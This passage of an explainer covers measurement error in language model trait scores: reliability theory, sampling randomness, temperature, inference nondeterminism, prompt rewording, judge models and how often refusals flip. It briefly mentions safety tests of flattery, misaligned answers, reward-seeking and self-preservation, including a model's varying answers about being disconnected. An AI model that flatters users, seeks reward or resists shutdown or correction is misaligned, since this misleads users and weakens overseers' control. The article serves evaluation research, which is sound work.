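# Sources of measurement error in language model trait scores

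## What is a trait score, and what counts as error in it?

A trait score is a number that summarises a language model's disposition, such as how agreeable or cautious it is, how readily it flatters its user, or how often it gives the harmful answers that researchers call misaligned. Developers use these scores to see how a round of training changed a model, and safety evaluators use them to compare models. Most of the methods come from psychology, where researchers have long known that people seldom get exactly the same result when they take a test twice, and the same is true of models. Some of the difference between two scores reflects a difference in disposition. The rest is measurement error, which depends on how the scores were measured.

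### From answers to a number

One way to produce a trait score is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Most such questionnaires use a Likert scale, with numbered answers from, say, 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory of this kind. Its neuroticism scale has 33 items like "I worry about things", where agreement indicates more neuroticism, and 27 reverse-keyed items like "I keep my cool", where agreement indicates less. Scorers flip the answers to the reverse-keyed items, so that a 2 on "I keep my cool" counts as a 4, and then average all 60 answers.

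Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used much the same procedure to give 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They presented each item separately, with the original instructions and answer options, extracted the number of the chosen option from each reply and averaged the numbers. Language models usually pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so Jung and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times, each with a different seed (the number that starts the random generator). Meyer and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero.

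The other way is to let the model write freely and grade what it writes. The grader is often a second language model, called a judge model, which rates each response according to a scoring instruction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled free responses at temperature 1.0 and used a judge model to score each one for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 70 on coherence, with the coherence threshold excluding gibberish. The share of responses that meet both conditions can serve as a trait score. Judge models can also rate how strongly a response expresses a trait, as in *PERSONA* (2026), where they scored personality traits in open answers from 0 to 100. Some evaluators use more than one judge. The leaderboard in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) averages the results of two.

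### True score, error and reliability

Psychologists describe measurement error with classical test theory, whose origins Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, place in Charles Spearman's work of 1904. The theory splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Lee and Harris define the true score as the average of the scores that would result from repeating the measurement over and over. Despite its name, it is not the real amount of agreeableness or caution inside the model. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a repetition. If the evaluator always uses the same prompt and varies only the seed, the true score is the model's average under that prompt, including any effect of the wording on the answers. If the evaluator wants to describe the model under any reasonable wording, the repetitions have to include different wordings,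 and the effect of the wording moves from the true score (T) to error (E). Lee and Harris state that no single definition of a repetition is correct and that the choice should depend on the intended use of the scores.

The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores. Under those assumptions the variance of the observed scores is simply the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

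reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 9 and the errors a variance of 3, the reliability is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 0.75. Few AI evaluators write any of this down, but *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most evaluations rely on the classical model, because they treat a language model's average over a set of questions as an unbiased but noisy estimate of what it can do.

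Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and averaging reduces it. A run is one complete generation of an answer under fixed settings. Averaging n independent runs divides the error variance of a single run by n. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 2 points.

Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A judge model that scores long answers too high has the same problem, and grading a thousand more answers would make the evaluator more confident in the score without correcting it.

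If a bias shifts every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A bias that differs from model to model is more troublesome because it adds repeatable differences between their scores. The formula counts those differences as true variance, so the bias raises the reliability, as Lee and Harris point out. This is a concern for questionnaires, where Meyer and colleagues found that most of the variation between their 56 models came from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

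A trait score is valid to the extent that it reflects the trait it is named after, and a reliable score can have very low validity. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, compares a personality test on a language model to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives a steady maximum reading that carries little information about the water. Jung and colleagues found that their tests gave moderately consistent scores across small changes to the items and prompts. But the sexism scores correlated negatively with bias in the reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and the racism scores with bias in the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. Some of these correlations were strong, and models that scored as less prejudiced tended, if anything, to behave in a more prejudiced way.

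### Who the respondents are

Reliability is a ratio of variances, so it depends on how much the objects of measurement, here usually models, differ from one another. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, notes that the same test, with the same amount of noise, can have lower reliability among university students than among everyone their age, because university students are more alike.

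Suppose a trait test has the same error variance, 4, in two groups of models. Among several dozen assorted models whose true scores have a variance of 36, its reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 0.90. Among successive versions of one commercial assistant, whose true scores have a variance of only 1, its reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.20. If an evaluator relied on the 0.90 from the first group and used the test to rank the versions of the assistant, the ranking would mostly reflect measurement error.

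Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed that a reliability coefficient can depend heavily on how much the answers differ in quality, even when the judge's error rate stays the same. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and erred on 4.72% of its verdicts. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only the spread in answer quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were at the same level of quality, to 0.68, when quality varied widely. On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so it could not be used to tell how accurate the judge was.

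The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in points, carries over somewhat better to a new group of models. It is the square root of the error variance, so it is 2 points in both invented groups above. Lee and Harris describe it as relatively insensitive to the make-up of the group, though it too will change if the new models are noisier.

In human testing it is obvious who the respondents are. For language models, researchers have given at least four answers:

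- **Different models.** Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, and counted two sizes from the same family as two. They concede that what makes a "model individual" remains an open question.
- **Fine-tuned variants**, meaning copies of one model that further training has pushed in different directions. A deliberately corrupted copy may differ so much from the original that almost any test will separate them, which is little help to somebody comparing two ordinary assistants.
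- **Persona prompts.** The template in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving questionnaires to models, instructs the model to act like a given persona who is taking part in a survey. A hundred personas then yield a hundred "respondents" from one model.
- **Repeated runs** of one model under one prompt. Lin warns against analysing 1,000 completions as if they were 1,000 independent participants, since this makes the confidence intervals artificially narrow.

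A reliability coefficient from one of these populations cannot be used for another. With persona prompts, the true variance comes from the personas, so high reliability means that the test can distinguish a model playing a shy librarian from the same model playing a salesman. It does not show whether the test can distinguish two models without personas. Jung and colleagues add that the result may depend on which personas the researcher picked. Repeated runs of one model under one prompt all share the same true score. Because there is no true variance between them, the reliability for telling them apart is zero, no matter how consistent the model is.

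Figures from human samples do not transfer to language models either. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) examines one questionnaire item on open-mindedness, for which the trait accounts for about 36% of the variance in human answers but only about 6% in a language model's. Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how strongly the items of a scale vary together, because they held that nobody yet knows how to put together a proper sample of language models.

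### Two training runs of one recipe

Training also involves chance. If a developer trains a model twice on the same recipe but with the examples in a different order, the two resulting checkpoints (saved states of a model) may behave differently. Each checkpoint has its own true score, and anyone who plans to deploy one of them should want a test that detects the difference. The difference counts as error only when the claim is about the recipe, for example that a certain kind of fine-tuning makes models less cautious, because another run of the same recipe could have produced a different score.

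Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, provides a rare comparison of variation between training runs with variation between repeated measurements. Han fine-tuned a model three times to write in a different Korean style, then measured how often it answered ambiguous social questions for which the right response is that the answer is unknown. The answer rate rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points in the three runs. Testing one checkpoint a second time changed the score by 0.013 points. The runs therefore differed by up to 0.67 points, about fifty times the change on retesting, though one repeat at temperature zero is thin evidence about measurement error in general. The measurement was very precise for any one of these checkpoints, but as an estimate of the recipe's effect, the average rise of 0.82 points has a standard error of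 roughly 0.2, which only more training runs can reduce.

In safety research, the sign of an effect can depend on the training seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure computer code with models fine-tuned on secure code, using two training seeds for each model. The insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored as more misaligned with both seeds, by 3.06 and 4.42 points. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the difference was 0.33 points in one direction with the first seed and 0.37 points in the other direction with the second. Without repeated tests of each checkpoint, it is hard to say how much of that reversal came from training and how much from measurement. Training several times is expensive, and many studies train only once. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports its behavioural rates from a single fine-tuning run per setting,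 but repeats one setting five times to gauge the training noise.

### What error does to correlations

Evaluators often want to know whether a trait score predicts something else, such as how a model behaves in use. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

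Lin considers a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the trait completely determined the behaviour and the researcher measured the behaviour without error, the observed correlation could not exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Established human tests commonly have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, which put the ceiling between 0.84 and 0.95. The measure of behaviour is usually noisy too. If its reliability is 0.70 and the true correlation is 0.50, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.26 for the inventory above, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the trait hardly matters.

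Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation. According to Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, this correction helps to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but it is no substitute for precise measurement. The correction also needs reliabilities from the same population as the correlation, and it assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If one judge model grades both the trait and the behaviour, and gives longer answers higher scores on both, the shared bias can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

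The error in a trait score can come from:

- the random draw of the output, when the same model receives the same prompt again;
- the wording and format of the prompt;
- the order of the answer options and of the questions;
- the judge model and its scoring instructions;
- the particular items on the test, out of all those that could have been there;
- the occasion, since a provider may update a model between one test and the next.

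## How much does a score change when only the random draw changes?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because each answer is drawn at random. How much this changes a trait score depends mostly on how evenly the model's probabilities are split between the possible answers, and on how many answers go into the score.

### How software draws an answer

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process step by step. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

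pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the logits, so the top token gets most of the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives the other tokens a better chance. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for an invented customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

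| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from the seed. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the first step, a number from 0.637 to 0.839 selects the second, and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A single different token near the start can therefore lead to a very different answer.

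Running the same model on the same prompt, with the same seed and the same computation, produces the same answer. The result is repeatable, but it is still one draw, and another seed might have produced a different score.

### What temperature 0 leaves in place

The formula can't take a temperature of zero, because it would divide by zero. Most software instead treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This removes the random draw but not the model's uncertainty. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.51 and "disagree" 0.49 will answer "agree" every time, and so will a model that gives "agree" 0.99. An evaluator who sees only these answers can't tell the two models apart.

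Answers at temperature 0 still vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy. This rarely matters, but if the top two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

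Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Deterministic routines were slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where even the faster of two versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

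Many of these differences in wording would leave a trait score unchanged. A change in score is more likely for models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors all affect greedy answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Some models don't let the evaluator choose temperature 0 at all; OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, accepts no temperature setting (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*).

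### How often a refusal changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often the random draw changes a model's response to a harmful request. The October 2026 revision covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds at each, for 70,080 answers in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

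| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Larsen calls this share the flip rate. It rises with the number of runs, since each run gives the label another chance to change, and averages 24.9% over all 20 runs per request. Other papers use the same name for the share of runs that depart from the majority label, which is much smaller. In Larsen's data, that share averages 2.3% at temperature 0 and 5.8% at temperature 1. Larsen's flip rate also depends on the set of labels. It fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance instead.

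For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single answer had the same label as the majority of several answers, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. At temperature 0, a single answer matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases. At temperature 1, a single answer matched in 90.3% of cases, and the majority of three answers matched in 94.8%. With all four temperatures pooled, one answer matched the majority of 20 in 92.5% of cases. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the answers being tested also counted towards the majority.

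Most of the instability came from borderline requests. About two thirds of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B kept the same label through all 20 runs. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89.3% of these 112 requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. The same was true of 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the gap between them is very large. Larsen suggests that it is unclear to the model whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A test with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look much less stable than a test about self-harm would.

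Some of the label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. So the judge alone caused at least 9 of this model's 81 label changes at temperature 0. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of the requests, it would have given mixed labels to about 51 of all 876, though requests that get five identical answers may not be typical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such requests. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

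Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. They certainly could for a single request, but the overall refusal rate varies much less because chance changes in opposite directions largely cancel out over 876 requests. If 5.8% of answers differ from the majority label and each request is run once, the random draw gives the refusal rate a standard error of at most √(0.058 ÷ 876), or about 0.8 percentage points.

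### Larger and newer models

Larsen tested four models far smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026 and cautions that larger ones may behave differently. The study shows that refusals can change with the seed, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a frontier model.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, with at least 30 samples per question. Some questions came from a safety test about self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to the model's training objectives. They divided each model's error into a consistent part, where the model keeps giving the same undesired answer, and a part that varies from sample to sample. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the varying part's share of the total error. For example, Sonnet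 4 responded differently to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models had a smaller share of error that varied between random draws on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed the same or grew with model size. Total error fell as the models got larger, so a growing share does not mean that the scores became noisier. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a more capable model will give steadier answers.

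More recent evidence comes mostly from tests of capability. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding test five times on a mid-range model, GLM-5.1. Half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gave the Astra Max configuration five more attempts at each of 29 scientific prediction tasks. Scores differed more between tasks than between attempts. As in Larsen's refusal results, a minority of unstable items produced most of the noise, with four tasks accounting for 71% of the variation between attempts.

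Overall scores are not always steady. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which one lucky run could produce.

In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the safety score from a single run of a safety-trained model typically lay 8.3 points from the average of ten runs on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs lay only 0.9 points away. The 0.9 figure greatly understates the error because those nine runs were also in the ten-run average, so the two averages could hardly differ. If the runs are independent, the average of nine new runs would typically lie about 2.9 points from the model's long-run average, and the measured difference between two such models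 would typically be off by about 4 points. That error is close to the smallest difference the paper proposes to detect with ten runs, which is 5 points.

Rare behaviour is harder still to measure. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which ran each of its safety tests for coding agents four times, warns that zero failures in four runs does not prove that an agent is reliably safe. An agent that fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance of passing all four runs. Low temperatures and few samples can also make every model in a comparison look good. One phase of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used both to imitate standard practice. Every model scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 in that phase, and several had no failures on most prompts.

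### Variation within items and between items

Running a test again reduces only one of the two kinds of variation in its average score. Answers to the same item differ from run to run, and the items themselves differ in how often they bring out the behaviour. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Zhou and colleagues give the formula for a test with N items and R runs of each:

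variance of the average score = (B + W ÷ R) ÷ N

Here B is the variance between items, computed from each item's long-run average, and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only W's contribution, while more items reduce the contributions of both.

Wang traces the use of this split in language model evaluation to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic's 2024 statistical advice. Miller recommended averaging several answers to each question, comparing models on the same questions, and allowing for questions that come in related groups. Wang notes that Miller gave no data on how much the averaging helps, but Wang and Zhou et al. have since supplied some.

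Suppose a test of flattery has 50 items. The model flatters the user with probability 0.05 on half of them and 0.55 on the other half, so its expected score is 0.30. Each item's probability is 0.25 away from 0.30, so B is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so W is the average of 0.0475 and 0.2475, which is 0.1475. With one run per item, the standard error is √((0.0625 + 0.1475) ÷ 50), or about 0.065.

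| Runs per item | Standard error over all possible items | Standard error for these 50 items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.035 | 0 |

The middle column applies if the evaluator wants to know how often the model flatters users in situations like these. Repeating the test never brings the standard error below 0.035, because a different 50 items might have brought out more or less flattery. The right-hand column applies if the score is meant to describe only these 50 items, for example when a developer reruns a fixed test after each update.

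Running 50 items ten times each produces as many answers as running 500 different items once each, but the standard error is 0.039 rather than about 0.020. An evaluator who treated the ten runs of 50 items as 500 independent observations would also calculate 0.020, about half the correct figure. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the same mistake made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

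Zhou and colleagues' data come from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, so there was little within-item variation for further runs to average out. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 45% in the flattery example. The researchers used a low temperature, 0.3, and expect reruns to help more at higher temperatures or on tests with more problems of medium difficulty.

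Wang found that reruns help much more when comparing two models. If both models answer the same questions, much of the variation between items cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The random draws don't cancel, so they usually make up most of the remaining variation. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for statistical significance if each answers every question once and their scores aren't compared question by question. With question-by-question comparison and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and the gain could be smaller for traits if models differ more in which items bring out the behaviour.

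### Averaging samples or reading the probabilities

When the answer is a single token, such as a number from 1 to 5, an evaluator can read the probability of each option instead of sampling. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, its expected answer is 4.4. The average of many samples would approach the same value, but a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.05. Reading the probabilities takes only one run and removes this part of the error, but it does not reduce the variation between items.

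This method requires the developer to make the probabilities available, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with any probability that goes to tokens outside the scale, such as the first word of a refusal. It also works badly for models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model has just written, and the model might reach a different number on another run. The evaluator then needs several runs anyway, as with free responses that a judge model grades. The probabilities are also not perfectly stable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the rounding differences described above as shifts in the token probabilities themselves, which means that they can affect results at any temperature.

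### Does temperature 0 give a better score?

Temperature 0 makes a score more repeatable, but it can also change what the score measures. Wang points out that averaging over many samples doesn't change the expected score, while lowering the temperature can. In the flattery example, suppose each answer is a single token, either flattering or not. At temperature 0, the model never flatters on the items with probability 0.05 and always flatters on the items with probability 0.55. Its score is 0.50 on every run, although at temperature 1 it flatters users only 30% of the time. If the second probability were 0.45, the score at temperature 0 would be 0.

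Temperature 0 makes the score repeatable but slightly less precise as an estimate over all possible items. Every item then scores either 0 or 1, so the variance between items rises from 0.0625 to 0.25. The standard error becomes √(0.25 ÷ 50), or 0.071, compared with 0.065 for one sampled run per item. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. The random draw contributed most of the noise at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions contributed most at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

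Temperature may also affect a safety score. In Larsen's data, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen doubts that this reflects safer behaviour, since high temperatures may simply produce less coherent answers that don't engage with the request. Lin notes that changing the temperature can also alter the correlations between a model's trait scores and other measures.

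The right temperature therefore depends on what the score is for. If a company runs its assistant at temperature 0, a test at temperature 0 measures the behaviour users will see. If the assistant samples its answers, the evaluator should test it at the same temperature and average several runs. Meyer and colleagues collected their questionnaire scores at temperature 0, so the scores reflect the models' most probable answers but not how probable the alternatives were.

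Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis, such as checking whether a change in the prompt or the software has altered a model's output. But near-ties can exaggerate the effect of a change in these runs. If a small change in wording lowers the probability of "agree" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer at temperature 0 reverses, while the share of "agree" answers across many samples at temperature 1 falls by only two percentage points.

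## How much does a score change when the question is reworded or reformatted?

Running the same prompt more times reduces the effect of random sampling on the score, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. A score based on one wording may reflect features of that text more than a disposition of the model, a risk that Lin calls "prompt archaeology". To check, the evaluator has to reword the question, which can easily change its meaning.

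### When is a reworded question still the same question?

Evaluators change prompts in three ways. A paraphrase changes an item's wording but keeps its meaning. A change of layout or answer format keeps the item but changes what surrounds it, such as the line breaks or the answer options. Other changes, such as telling the model to play a character, alter what the test measures.

To tell these apart, the evaluator can check whether the two versions give the model the same task, have the same item content, allow the same answers, and use the same scoring rule.

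| Change | What differs | Can it count as random error? |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" becomes "Response:" | Nothing on the list | Yes |
| "I worry about things" becomes "I am terrified of things" | Content | No |
| A five-point scale becomes yes or no | Answer format and scoring | No |
| Multiple choice becomes an open question with a judge model | Answer format and scoring | No |
| "You are a normal person" is added at the start | Task | No |

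Content is the hardest of the four to judge. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests on language models, reworded the item "Worry about things" as "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues", and its researchers checked the paraphrases by hand. But anxiety is arguably stronger than worry, so a model that rates itself 3 on the worry item and 2 on the anxiety item may be consistent.

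Rewording an item can also make it less familiar to the model. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) used reworded items because the published questionnaires were probably in the models' training data. A model may repeat a memorized answer to the original item but have none for the paraphrase. Comparing several paraphrases with one another mostly avoids this problem.

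The evaluator should make these judgements before looking at the scores, because excluding paraphrases that gave different results would make wording seem to matter less than it does.

Only differences between versions that match on all four points can count as random error, because those versions share one true score. The evaluator can treat them as a sample of all the wordings that would have done equally well, and averaging over more of them brings the score closer to the model's average across all such wordings. Averaging a yes-or-no version with an open question does not do this, because the result depends on how many versions of each type the evaluator included. A large difference between the two types may also be a real finding about the model, which the label "error" would hide.

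### Early tests on questionnaires

The first systematic tests used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, collected 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments and asked 17 models to answer them at temperature 0. Each question asked for a yes or no response to a statement. The researchers then varied details that should not matter, such as the spaces after a colon or the symbols between parts of the prompt.

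Some of the small models gave no valid answers under certain layouts. With Falcon-7B, a single space after the colon cut the share of valid answers from 100% to zero. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 99% of the time in every layout, but 3% to 16% of its answers differed from those under the standard layout.

Shu and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each statement, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it. A consistent model should reverse its answer. Of the 15 models that answered reliably enough to test, 10 did no better than about chance. A model that answers yes to everything would look consistent across layouts but fail every negated question. Negated items therefore check for response bias, and their results don't belong in an estimate of random error from wording.

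*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents TRAIT, a personality test for language models with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, 1,000 for each of eight traits. The researchers borrowed the idea of parallel forms from psychology, which is that two versions of a test should give the same result. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each question, and the researchers counted how often a model's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged across eight models.

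| Test | Paraphrased item | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (44 items) | 22.9% | 37.2% |
| IPIP-NEO (300 items) | 24.5% | 44.5% |
| TRAIT, Big Five questions | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| Short Dark Triad (27 items) | 27.3% | 54.7% |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad questions | 16.8% | 28.1% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the second covers three sets of instructions, which gives each answer more chances to change. When Lee and colleagues paraphrased the questions, TRAIT was no steadier than the human questionnaires on the Big Five, but it was clearly steadier on the Dark Triad, a group of three socially harmful traits.

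These percentages describe single answers, and a trait score usually changes much less. If a paraphrase reverses 24.5% of the answers on a test with two possible answers per item, equally often in each direction and independently across items, the score would typically change by about 16 percentage points on a 10-item scale and about 1.6 points on a 1,000-item scale. But if the new wording pushes most answers in the same direction, a longer test does not reduce the change in this way.

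### Results on newer models

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese and English. They ran each questionnaire five times with one set of instructions and five times with a reworded set that kept the same meaning, response options and output rules. Scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while those for other models changed more or changed mainly in one language. Scores on a questionnaire about moral values were the most sensitive to the rewording. Scores for social dominance and sadism were comparatively stable, perhaps because most models score near the bottom of those scales and have little room to move.

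Two features of the design probably inflate the effect of the wording. The researchers used the first instructions in April 2026 and the second in June, and they point out that a model update between those dates could look like an effect of wording. They also matched single runs and averaged the absolute differences, so random differences between runs don't cancel out. If runs under one prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs will differ by about 2.3 points on average even when the wording has no effect. The two GPT models were among the most repeatable under unchanged instructions, so part of their apparent robustness to wording may be low random variation. A fair comparison would subtract the difference between two runs with the same prompt.

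The wording also affected whether models answered. Shao and colleagues asked each item up to five times before recording a non-answer. Under the first instructions, non-answers made up 13.3% of items overall, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each trait score was the average of the items the model answered, so two equivalent prompts can produce scores based on different items. Reports should therefore give the non-answer rate next to the score.

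Translation is harder to classify. A translated item is meant to keep the same content, but switching from English to Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty and respect for authority and lower scores for fairness and agreeableness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences of 5% to 20% between translations of the same item. Few evaluators can establish that a translated item means exactly the same thing as the original, so it is safer to report scores for each language separately than to average them.

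### The same items as multiple choice and as open questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) contains the most detailed test of how answer format affects safety scores. Its main study examined whether safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times to complete one task. The study covered six models, four safety tests and 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points. Gringras noticed that map-reduce was also dropping the answer options from nearly all of the separate calls, and designed a further experiment to measure how much the format alone might affect scores.

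That experiment used 220 items, each written as both a multiple-choice question and an open question. Five models answered each version twice, once through a direct call and once through a simple scaffold that kept the whole question together, giving 4,400 answers. The scaffold barely changed the overall results, so the table combines the direct and scaffolded answers. It shows the percentage of answers that were safe or correct, with differences calculated before rounding.

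| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
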